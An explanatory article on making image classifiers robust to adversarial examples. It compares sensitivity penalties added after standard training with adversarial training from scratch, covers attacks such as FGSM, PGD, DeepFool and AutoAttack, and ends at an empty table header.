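# Adding a robustness penalty after standard training, compared with adversarial training from scratch

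## What does it mean to make a network robust after it has been trained?

A neural network that classifies images can score well on ordinary photographs and still fail when someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and they call a network robust when such changes rarely alter its answer. Ordinary training does not make a network robust. One remedy is to train the finished network a little longer, with an added penalty on how much its output changes in response to small changes in its input. The main alternative, adversarial training, uses adversarial examples as training data from the start. The two methods differ in both what they optimise and when they begin, which makes them harder to compare.

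### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The network uses these numbers to compute one score, called a logit, for each class. The logits for K classes are written z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The network then predicts the class with the highest probability.

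Training also needs a measure of how wrong an answer is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class y:

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log(e^z₁ + … + e^z_K)

The loss is close to zero when the network assigns nearly all the probability to the right class, and it grows as that probability falls. Standard training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, in many small steps to lower the average loss on unmodified images. Each step requires computing the derivative of the loss with respect to θ, and the same procedure can compute the derivative with respect to the image. This input gradient shows which pixel values to change, and in which direction, to make the loss rise fastest. Most attacks and the penalties use it.

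Croce and Hein (2020) formally define an adversarial example in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. For an image x that the network classifies correctly, an adversarial example is another valid image, at a distance of at most ε from x, that the network misclassifies.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that linearity is enough to explain why such images exist so close to the originals. Suppose a unit multiplies n inputs by n weights of average size m and adds the results. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, moves the sum by εmn. The effect grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 picture and a shift of 3% of the brightness range, the sum moves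 by almost a hundred times m. Random noise of the same size moves the sum far less because its contributions tend to cancel.

### The perturbation budget and the two accuracies

The perturbation budget ε means little unless the norm used to measure the perturbation is also given. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, explain the common norms in terms of pixels. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget limits how much each value can change but lets the attacker change all of them at once. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean distance, which stays small when many values change slightly and rises quickly when a few change a lot.

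Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale this range to run from 0 to 1, so one level is 1/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every colour value move up or down by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 could end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is a little over two levels per value when spread evenly over the image. Changing every value by the full 8/255 would give an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, so the two budgets are not interchangeable.

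RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, reports two figures for each network. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when a stated attack may alter each image within a stated budget. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the leaderboard's budgets as 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's survey has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%.

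Standard training does not give a network high accuracy under attack, even when its clean accuracy is high. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) tested three publicly available ImageNet networks with clean accuracies between 76% and 86%. Under a strong attack at 4/255, the accuracy of all three fell to 0%.

### The attacks

Robust accuracy measured with any attack is an upper limit on the true figure, because a better attack may succeed on images where that one failed. Four attacks recur in work on penalties and adversarial training.

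The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, perturbs an input in a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input x, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full budget ε in that direction, giving x + ε·sign(∇ₓL). The method is fast, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that it isn't designed to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

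Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step at a smaller size, computing a new gradient each time. After each step, it projects the image back into the permitted region. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping every value that has moved too far from its original. The number in a name such as PGD-20 is the number of steps.

DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the shortest change to an image that flips the network's answer, with no fixed budget. It treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary between classes, and repeats until the class changes. The robustness score is the length of that change divided by the length of the image, both in ℓ2, averaged over the test set. A higher score means a more robust network. *DeepFool* reports scores of about 0.2 for a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 0.023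 for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.0019 for an ImageNet network. The search does not always find the shortest change, so the score can overstate a network's robustness. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) presents newer variants that outperform other attacks of this kind.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled so that nobody would have to tune an attack by hand for each new defence. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, only queries the network. Because Square Attack doesn't use gradients, it helps detect gradient masking, where a network looks robust only because its gradients mislead the attack. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, and it has become the common one.

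A network's measured robustness can depend heavily on which attack is used to test it. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) reports results for several attacks on a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, with standard training on CIFAR-10. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the network's robust accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM, 11.0% under a version of DeepFool, 0.5% under PGD-7 and 0.2% under PGD-20. Testing with FGSM alone would have made this undefended network seem considerably robust.

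### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Goodfellow and colleagues also used their attack, FGSM, to generate training examples. On MNIST, a network with standard training misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training on a mixture of clean and FGSM images reduced the error to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its present form. They replaced the ordinary goal, a low average loss on the training images, with a low average loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

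min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the image and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains it. In practice, each training step takes a batch of images, runs several PGD steps against the network, and then updates θ to lower the loss on the altered images. Each update changes the network slightly, so the attack has to start again for the next batch.

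Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, and the evidence for using PGD instead is empirical. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as a sign that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better. Their best CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate against the strongest attack they tried.

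An ordinary training step passes through the network twice, once forward to compute the loss and once backward to compute the gradient. Each PGD step in adversarial training adds two more passes, so three PGD steps bring the total to eight. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured almost exactly this fourfold increase on their hardware, where each batch took 3.9 times as long. More attack steps require more computation, and Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) report in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* that adversarial training usually takes eight to ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

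### Why start from a finished network

Fine-tuning means training a network further from its existing parameters instead of starting from random ones. It usually takes fewer passes over the data than the original training. It is often used to adapt a network to a new task, with a new final layer for the new classes. When the goal is robustness, the task can stay the same and only the training objective changes.

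The reasons for making a network robust after it has been trained are largely practical. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) observes that nearly all the widely used networks in public repositories are non-robust, and that robust pretraining is uncommon and takes a lot of computation. Someone who wants a robust network can therefore either download an accurate but non-robust one for free and modify it, or run adversarial training from scratch. Jeddi and colleagues point out that some published networks can hardly be retrained from scratch, because their accuracy depends on billions of weakly labelled images or on a training pipeline that outsiders cannot reproduce. Starting from a trained network also saves time. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started all their main ImageNet experiments from a public checkpoint (a saved set of trained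 parameters), which cut each run from roughly three weeks to one on eight graphics processors.

### Objective and timing

Researchers try to make a network robust by penalizing its sensitivity at clean inputs or by minimizing its loss on adversarial examples. They can use either objective from the start of training or only after standard training, and they have tried all four combinations.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalised the size of the input gradient throughout training, an idea they trace to a 1992 method called double backpropagation. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, first used standard training to bring the network to a high accuracy, then added a penalty on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all the outputs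 with respect to all the inputs. Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples from the start, while Jeddi and colleagues used adversarial fine-tuning, a short period of PGD training after standard training.

| | From scratch | After standard training |
|---|---|---|
| **Penalty on clean inputs** | Input-gradient penalty (Ross and Doshi-Velez) | Jacobian penalty (Jakubovitz and Giryes) |
| **Adversarial examples** | PGD adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | Adversarial fine-tuning (Jeddi and colleagues) |

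Many of the comparisons people most want to make are between a penalty added late and adversarial training from scratch, which differ in both the method and when it is applied. For example, in a 2018 paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a standard-trained ResNet-18 for 20 epochs (passes over the training data) with a penalty on the curvature of the loss, and reached a robust accuracy of 36.3% on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 at 8/255. They compared this with the 43.7% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training from scratch.

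The two published figures aren't enough to determine how much of the 7.4-point gap comes from starting late and how much from using a penalty instead of adversarial examples. If adversarial fine-tuning of the same network would also have reached 43.7%, then the late start made no difference, and the whole gap is due to the penalty being a weaker objective. If it would have reached only 36.3%, then the penalty is as good as adversarial examples, and the whole gap comes from starting late. A result in between would mean that both contributed.

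In their study of the geometry of robust networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used adversarial fine-tuning to separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training from scratch. They report 56.9% robust accuracy for the fine-tuned network, but at a budget of 4/255 rather than 8/255, so this result cannot fill the missing cell.

Some experiments separate the effect of timing from the effect of the objective. Jakubovitz and Giryes applied the same penalties on MNIST both from the start and after standard training, so only the timing differed. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started both a gradient penalty and adversarial training from a standard ImageNet checkpoint, so only the objective differed. The first result may not hold for adversarial training, and the second may not hold for training from scratch. According to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025),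 a benchmark of robust fine-tuning across 40 pretrained networks, training behaviour seen from scratch need not carry over to fine-tuning, so the objective that works best from random parameters may not work best on a network already trained for its task.

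## Why does penalising sensitivity make a network harder to fool?

An attack succeeds once some wrong class has a higher logit than the correct one. The size of the pixel change needed depends on how far the correct logit is ahead and how quickly changes to the pixels can reduce that lead. Ordinary training already increases the lead, because the cross-entropy loss falls as the correct logit rises above the others. A sensitivity penalty limits how quickly the lead can shrink.

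### Four penalties

Penalised training minimises the average of L + λR over the training images, where L is the ordinary loss, R measures the network's sensitivity at an image, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the loss. The gradient of the logit of class k with respect to the input is ∇z_k. The Jacobian J has rows ∇z₁ to ∇z_K, and the Hessian H contains all second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 norm, and ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

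| Penalty | R at one image | What it keeps small |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | ‖∇ₓL‖² | How fast the loss can rise |
| Cross-Lipschitz | (1/K²) Σ_j Σ_k ‖∇z_j − ∇z_k‖² | How fast one logit can gain on another |
| Jacobian | ‖J‖_F² = Σ_k ‖∇z_k‖² | How fast the logits can change |
| Curvature | ‖H‖_F² | How fast the input gradient can change |

Hein and Andriushchenko introduced the cross-Lipschitz penalty in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017). Jakubovitz and Giryes summed the Jacobian penalty over the images and then took the square root, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used an approximation of the curvature penalty.

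The input gradient is a weighted combination of the rows of the Jacobian. For the cross-entropy loss, the chain rule gives

∇ₓL = Σ_k p_k ∇z_k − ∇z_y

where p_k is the probability of class k and y is the correct class. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the input gradient is at most a fiftieth as long as the longest row of J. The input-gradient penalty therefore has little effect on images that the network classifies correctly and with confidence, even if their logits are very sensitive. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, give this as a reason to penalise the Jacobian instead. It matters particularly for a penalty added late, because by then the network is usually confident on most of its training images.

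The cross-Lipschitz and Jacobian penalties differ in how they treat changes that all logits share. Adding the same function to every logit leaves the probabilities, the loss and the prediction as they were. It also leaves the cross-Lipschitz penalty unchanged, as Hein and Andriushchenko intended, but it can change the Jacobian norm. Expanding the squares shows the exact relation:

Σ_j Σ_k ‖∇z_j − ∇z_k‖² = 2K‖J‖_F² − 2‖Σ_k ∇z_k‖²

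When the rows of J sum to zero, the two penalties differ only by a constant factor. Otherwise, the Jacobian penalty also suppresses a shared component that doesn't affect the prediction.

### The distance to the nearest error

Suppose that the logits change linearly with the input near an image x. A change δ then turns the lead of the correct class over class k from z_y − z_k into

(z_y − z_k) + (∇z_y − ∇z_k)·δ

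The lead shrinks fastest when δ points directly against ∇z_y − ∇z_k, and it then falls by ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖ for every unit of ℓ2 distance. The boundary with class k therefore lies at the distance

d_k = (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖

DeepFool uses the same formula for each of its steps. The nearest error is at the smallest d_k over all the wrong classes.

Jakubovitz and Giryes turn this into a bound that contains only the Jacobian norm. For any two vectors a and b, ‖a − b‖² + ‖a + b‖² equals 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖², so ‖a − b‖² can't exceed 2(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²). Let a and b be two rows of J. Their squared lengths add up to at most ‖J‖_F², because the Frobenius norm counts all the rows. The denominator is then at most √2‖J‖_F, and the distance d to the nearest error satisfies

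d ≥ min over k ≠ y of (z_y − z_k) / (√2 ‖J‖_F)

If the correct logit for an image exceeds the next-highest logit by 4 and the Jacobian norm is 2, the nearest misclassified input is at least 4 / (1.414 × 2) = 1.41 away. If training halves the norm and leaves the logit gap at 4, the bound doubles to 2.83.

The true linear distance can be larger than the bound. With two inputs and two classes, the rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give a norm of 2. They point in opposite directions, so the error is 1.41 away, which equals the bound. The rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) give the same norm and the same bound, but their difference has length 2 and the error is at distance 2. More classes make the bound looser, because J has K rows and only two of them matter for any one boundary. If all the rows are equally long, the bound is at least 2.2 times too small for ten classes and 22 times too small for a thousand. *Matrix-Free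 Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises the two-to-infinity norm of the Jacobian, which is the length of its longest row. The distance is also at least the gap divided by twice that length, for any number of classes.

A smaller Jacobian norm does not by itself make a network more robust. Halving all the logits in the example reduces the gap to 2 and the norm to 1, so the bound is still 2 / (1.414 × 1) = 1.41. The order of the logits doesn't change for any input, so every adversarial example still works, even though the squared penalty falls to a quarter of its value.

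The ordinary loss discourages a network from reducing its gradients merely by shrinking its logits. With two classes, narrowing the logit gap from 4 to 2 raises the cross-entropy loss from 0.018 to 0.127. The penalty weight determines whether this increase is enough to deter the shrinking. *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) uses the same reasoning to explain why one form of defensive distillation, an early defence, failed. It made the gradients smaller by raising the softmax temperature, a number that divides all the logits. But a high temperature also pushes every class towards the same probability, which closes the gap.

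Something similar may have happened to a lesser degree in Jakubovitz and Giryes's experiments. On MNIST, their penalty cut the average Jacobian norm from 0.14 to 0.0315, a factor of 4.4, but the DeepFool score rose by a factor of only 1.7. One likely reason is that the gaps shrank along with the norm.

### A gradient penalty as one-step adversarial training

Adversarial training asks how high the loss can rise within a fixed budget. To first order, a Taylor expansion gives the answer. Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓL, with one entry gᵢ for each pixel value:

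L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker choose each δᵢ freely between −ε and ε. Each term is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, and it then contributes ε|gᵢ|. The worst loss is therefore about

L(x) + ε Σᵢ |gᵢ| = L(x) + ε‖g‖₁

For an input gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and a budget of 0.1, the worst change is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which raises the loss by 0.08. This change is the FGSM attack. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker would move along the gradient and raise the loss by ε‖g‖₂.

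Random noise of the same size typically changes the loss by only about ε‖g‖₂. If all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient have similar sizes, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation changes the loss about 55 times as much.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, use this expansion to connect penalties with adversarial training. Suppose that half the training loss comes from clean images and half from FGSM examples, similar to the mixture that Goodfellow and colleagues used. Then

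½L(x) + ½L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖₁

Training on the mixture is thus, to first order, the same as training on clean images with an ℓ1 gradient penalty of weight ε/2, where ε is the attacker's budget. For ℓ2 attacks, the matching penalty is the ℓ2 norm of the gradient.

Most gradient penalties use the squared norm, which corresponds to a slightly different attacker. Finlay and Oberman replace the fixed budget with a term ‖δ‖²/(2τ) that is subtracted from the attacker's gain, so the attacker may move any distance. When the loss is linear, the attacker's best net gain is (τ/2)‖g‖², which is a squared penalty. If the loss curves upwards by at most C, the penalty must use τ/(1 − τC) in place of τ to remain an upper bound on that gain. With τ = 0.1, a curvature of 5 doubles the required weight, and at a curvature of 10 no finite weight works.

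In a linear model there is no curvature, so the first-order calculation of the change in output is exact. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studies models that depend on the input only through a weighted sum, with weight vector w. An ℓ2 attacker with budget ε can shift that sum by exactly ε‖w‖. For a squared error with residual r, the worst loss is

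(|r| + ε‖w‖)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖²

The last term is the penalty used in ridge regression, a standard method that keeps weights small. Sabelli proves that for Gaussian data from a single class, adversarial training on this loss reaches the solution of a ridge regression whenever it converges. In this simple case, adversarial training therefore produces the same model as training on clean data with a suitable penalty.

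Deep networks aren't linear, so the equivalence has to be tested on them empirically. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using gradient penalties, one-step adversarial examples or seven-step PGD examples at various strengths. The curves for each penalty and its matching one-step attack almost coincided. All the methods, including PGD training, gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties were nearly interchangeable once rescaled, because the two norms of the gradient rose and fell together.

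This is good evidence for small perturbations, but the attacks in that comparison changed each pixel value by at most 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. The expansion is less accurate for larger perturbations, so the result does not show that a gradient penalty can match PGD training at 8/255.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also refine the older argument that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of inputs. A unit with n inputs usually starts training with weights scaled in proportion to 1/√n, so the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows with √n instead of n. They proved this for untrained networks and found the same growth after training when they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side. Strong PGD training eventually removed the dependence on image size.

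### Where the linear approximation fails

Both the distance bound and the link to adversarial training use gradients at the clean image, but the gradients may grow as an attacker moves away from it. Hein and Andriushchenko prove a guarantee that accounts for this. They write the change in the gap as an integral of the gradient difference along the path from x to x + δ, then replace the gradient difference with its largest value in a ball of radius R around x. The prediction cannot change within that ball if, for every wrong class, the gap divided by that largest value is at least R.

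Suppose the gap is 4 and the gradient difference has length 2 at the image, but length 4 somewhere within distance 1 of it. The linear formula puts the boundary at distance 2, while the theorem guarantees only a distance of 1. The two distances are equal for linear classifiers. Finding the largest gradient difference in a ball is difficult, and Hein and Andriushchenko derived a bound on it only for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer. Their penalty therefore uses the gradients at the training images instead, so training with it does not provide the guarantee.

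Jakubovitz and Giryes measured Jacobian norms on MNIST and found that their penalty cut the average norm by a factor of 4.4 at clean images, where the penalty acts. The reduction was smaller at images altered by DeepFool, where the norm fell from 0.188 to 0.055, a factor of 3.4.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculate the effect of curvature by adding the second-order term to the expansion:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

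They consider two classes and call the network fooled when the loss has risen by an amount c, the loss gap. Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, that is, the strongest upward curvature in any direction. A step of length a can raise the loss by at most ‖g‖a + ½νa². The attack fails as long as this is less than c, and solving the quadratic equation gives a lower bound on the distance:

d ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

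An attack that moves along u, the direction of strongest curvature, gives an upper bound of the same form as the lower bound, with |g·u| in place of ‖g‖. The table gives both bounds for a gradient norm of 1, a loss gap of 1 and |g·u| = 0.5. The entries for zero curvature are the limits of the formulas.

| Curvature ν | Lower bound on distance | Upper bound on distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
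| 2 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The networks in all three rows have the same loss and the same gradient at the clean image, so a first-order calculation would put the error at distance 1 for each. With a curvature of 8, the actual distance is less than half that.

The formula also shows that a gradient penalty can achieve little when the curvature stays high. As the gradient shrinks to zero, the first-order distance grows without limit, but the lower bound only approaches √(2c/ν). With a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 8, the bound is 0.39. Removing the gradient raises it to 0.50, while removing the curvature instead raises it to 1.

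The two bounds are equal when the gradient points in the direction of strongest curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this alignment on CIFAR-10, on a scale where 1 means parallel. It averaged 0.43 after standard training and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The bounds are therefore fairly tight if the quadratic approximation holds.

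This alignment also makes the curvature penalty affordable. The Hessian of a CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, too many to compute at every training step. For a single direction v, however, the difference between two gradients shows how strongly the loss curves. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore penalise

R = ‖∇ₓL(x + hv) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

where h is a small step and v is the sign of the input gradient, scaled to length 1. Since the gradient tends to point where the curvature is high, this one direction stands in for the whole matrix. The penalty looks at a nearby point, as FGSM training does, but compares the gradients there instead of minimising the loss.

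The finite step has another advantage in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The logits of these networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and their slope changes only at the kinks between pieces. A Hessian computed at one point misses these kinks, but a comparison across a distance h can detect them. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025), which derives a Jacobian penalty and a curvature penalty from one second-order expansion, avoids the problem by replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth function.

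The loss of a ReLU network still has some curvature at a single point, because the softmax and the logarithm are curved. That part of the Hessian is Jᵀ(D − ppᵀ)J, where p is the vector of class probabilities and D is the diagonal matrix with the same entries. The Jacobian penalty shrinks J, so it also reduces this part of the curvature. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, suspect that the input-gradient penalty in Ross and Doshi-Velez's results also worked partly by lowering the curvature.

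Jakubovitz and Giryes make the stronger claim that their penalty also makes the decision boundaries less positively curved. To argue this, they approximate the Hessian of each logit by the outer product of the logit's gradient with itself. In the ReLU networks they tested, the true Hessian of each logit is zero almost everywhere, so this part of their justification is weak.

Curvature, like the Jacobian norm, can fall without any gain in robustness. For example, halving the loss function halves both its gradient and its Hessian. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide the Hessian's norm by the gradient's norm to get normalised curvature. If κ = ν/‖g‖ is the normalised curvature and d₁ = c/‖g‖ is the first-order distance, the lower bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues becomes (√(1 + 2κd₁) − 1)/κ. The ratio of this bound to d₁ depends only on the product κd₁ and falls as that product grows.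 A network with a large first-order distance therefore needs low normalised curvature for the bound to stay close to that distance.

### From training images to new images

A penalty acts on the training images, but robustness matters on new images, where the gradients may not also be small. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that as training went on, the average gradient norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images.

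Wu and Li give a theoretical account of when a Jacobian penalty should generalise. They first show that the penalised loss is an upper limit on the linearised loss under attack. The input gradient equals Jᵀ times the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, and that difference has a length of at most √2. For an ℓ2 budget, the first-order loss under attack is therefore at most

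L + √2 ε‖J‖_F

For an ℓ∞ budget, the upper bound is L + ε‖J‖₁,₁, where ‖J‖₁,₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries of J. Wu and Li multiply the penalty by an adjustable weight because the full bound may penalise the network too strongly. With a weight below 1, the penalised loss may no longer be an upper bound.

Their main result bounds the gap between the average penalised loss on the training images and its expected value on new images. With high probability, the gap is at most a complexity term plus a term that shrinks as the number of training images n grows. The first term is based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs. Wu and Li prove that for the ℓ∞ penalty this complexity grows roughly as r√(P/n), where P is the number of parameters and r is an upper limit on the average Jacobian norm over the training images. For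 the ℓ2 penalty, the dependence on n and P is the same, and the complexity again falls as the Jacobian norm falls. A penalty that keeps this norm small therefore tightens the bound for both the ordinary and the penalised loss.

The proof assumes fully connected ReLU networks, a limit on the total size of the weights, bounded inputs, and training and test images drawn independently from the same distribution. It also assumes that the loss and the Jacobian norms are bounded and that no hidden unit receives an input of exactly zero. The limit r needs care because it depends on the training images, whereas the standard theory requires a class of functions fixed in advance. Wu and Li suggest using the largest r that any training set would produce, but this could be much larger than the value measured in one experiment.

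The theorem covers the penalised loss, so it gives no guarantee about robust accuracy, and its numerical values are far too large to be useful predictions. Wu and Li tested a five-layer network with more than 100,000 weights on MNIST, using 1,000 training images. At their strongest ℓ∞ penalty, the average Jacobian norm was 76.7. With these values, their limit on the complexity of the ordinary loss alone exceeds 11,000, while guessing at random among ten digits gives a loss of 2.3. The theorem still gives a reason to expect better generalisation from a smaller Jacobian norm.

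The experiment supports that expectation only in part. The penalised loss stayed above the loss under PGD throughout training, as the theory predicts, although PGD may miss the worst perturbation. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the strongest penalty raised robust accuracy on the test images from 69.2% to 87.6%. The gap between training and test robust accuracy fell only slightly, from 12.6 to 11.3 points, and with a weaker penalty it was slightly larger, at 13.3. Most of the gain came from higher robust accuracy on the training images, which rose from 81.8% to 98.9%.

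## Is it better to add the penalty after training than from the start?

The distance bound depends only on the finished network's logit gaps and gradients, so it gives no reason to prefer an early or a late start. Jakubovitz and Giryes, who proposed adding the Jacobian penalty after standard training, compared the two on MNIST with three different penalties. The late start did slightly better each time.

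### The two-phase procedure

Jakubovitz and Giryes used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes. Their MNIST network, taken from a software tutorial, has two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Their network for both CIFAR datasets has eight convolutional and two fully connected layers.

The first phase is standard training with the cross-entropy loss alone, until the network is stable at a high test accuracy. This gave a clean accuracy of 99.08% on MNIST, 88.79% on CIFAR-10 and 59.64% on CIFAR-100. The second phase continues from those parameters and minimises

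Σᵢ L(xᵢ) + λ √(Σᵢ ‖J(xᵢ)‖_F²)

where the sums run over the training images. At each step, the procedure takes a batch of unmodified images and computes the loss as before. It then computes the gradient of every logit with respect to the pixels and combines these gradients into the penalty. Finally, it differentiates the total with respect to θ and updates the parameters.

The penalty weight λ was 0.1 for MNIST (in batches of 500 images), 0.5 for CIFAR-10 (batches of 128) and 0.02 for CIFAR-100 (batches of 96). These values aren't directly comparable. If the formula applies to one batch as written, the loss grows in proportion to the number of images but the penalty grows only with the square root of that number, so the same λ has less effect in a larger batch.

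Jakubovitz and Giryes also tried penalising the Jacobian of an earlier layer's output. On MNIST, moving the penalty back by one layer reduced the DeepFool score from 0.342 to 0.282, and moving it back by two reduced it to 0.232. They suggest that the later layers, which the penalty no longer covers, can offset its effect. Penalising the Jacobian at perturbed images instead of clean ones did not help either.

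### Early against late on MNIST

The timing test compared training the MNIST network with each penalty from the first step against adding the same penalty after standard training. Without any penalty, the network had a clean accuracy of 99.08% and a DeepFool score of 0.2067.

| Penalty | Clean accuracy, early start | Clean accuracy, late start | DeepFool score, early start | DeepFool score, late start |
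|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 99.25% | 99.44% | 0.2343 | 0.2403 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 98.64% | 98.91% | 0.2903 | 0.2999 |
| Jacobian | 98.35% | 98.44% | 0.3289 | 0.3424 |

Starting late raised clean accuracy by 0.09 to 0.27 percentage points and the DeepFool score by about 3 to 4%. Weakening the penalty alone would probably have raised accuracy but lowered robustness, so the late start did more than that. Interpolating between the late-start networks with λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.1 allows a rough comparison at equal robustness. At a DeepFool score of 0.3289, the interpolated clean accuracy is about 98.57%, compared with 98.35% for the early-start network with that score.

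Jakubovitz and Giryes attribute the result to separating the two goals. The network first trains purely for accuracy, and the second phase then only slightly changes a network that already performs well. A penalty applied from the start interferes with learning the task. This explains the higher accuracy but not the higher DeepFool score. One possible reason for the higher score is that it also depends on the logit gaps, which may be wider at the start of the second phase if the network has first trained without a penalty. They report no measurements of the gaps that could confirm this.

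The choice of penalty mattered much more than the timing. With a late start, the Jacobian penalty's DeepFool score was 42% higher than the input-gradient penalty's. Starting each penalty early gave 82% to 90% of the improvement in that score that starting it late did.

Differences this small could be partly chance. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the gains in clean accuracy amount to 9, 19 and 27 images. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting parameters can give different results on a few images, and Jakubovitz and Giryes report no repeated runs. The agreement between the three penalties is only weak evidence of a real effect, because if timing made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the late start would still do better in all three on a given measure one time in eight.

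A more serious problem is that the late-start networks may have trained for longer. The paper does not give the length of the second phase, and it has no control network that received the same extra training without a penalty. Clean accuracy was 99.08% for the undefended network, 99.25% with an early start to the input-gradient penalty, and 99.44% with a late start. The penalty probably caused some of the improvement, since accuracy rose with the early start too. But extra training could account for all of the late start's 0.19-point advantage over the early start.

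The choice of λ may also have favoured the late start. The sweep that led to λ = 0.1 for the Jacobian penalty used late-start networks, and a penalty applied throughout training might work best at a different λ. Jakubovitz and Giryes report similar timing results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but give figures only for MNIST.

### How strong should the penalty be?

They varied λ for the late Jacobian penalty on two datasets. The table gives a selection of the results.

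| λ | MNIST clean accuracy | MNIST DeepFool score | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 DeepFool score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
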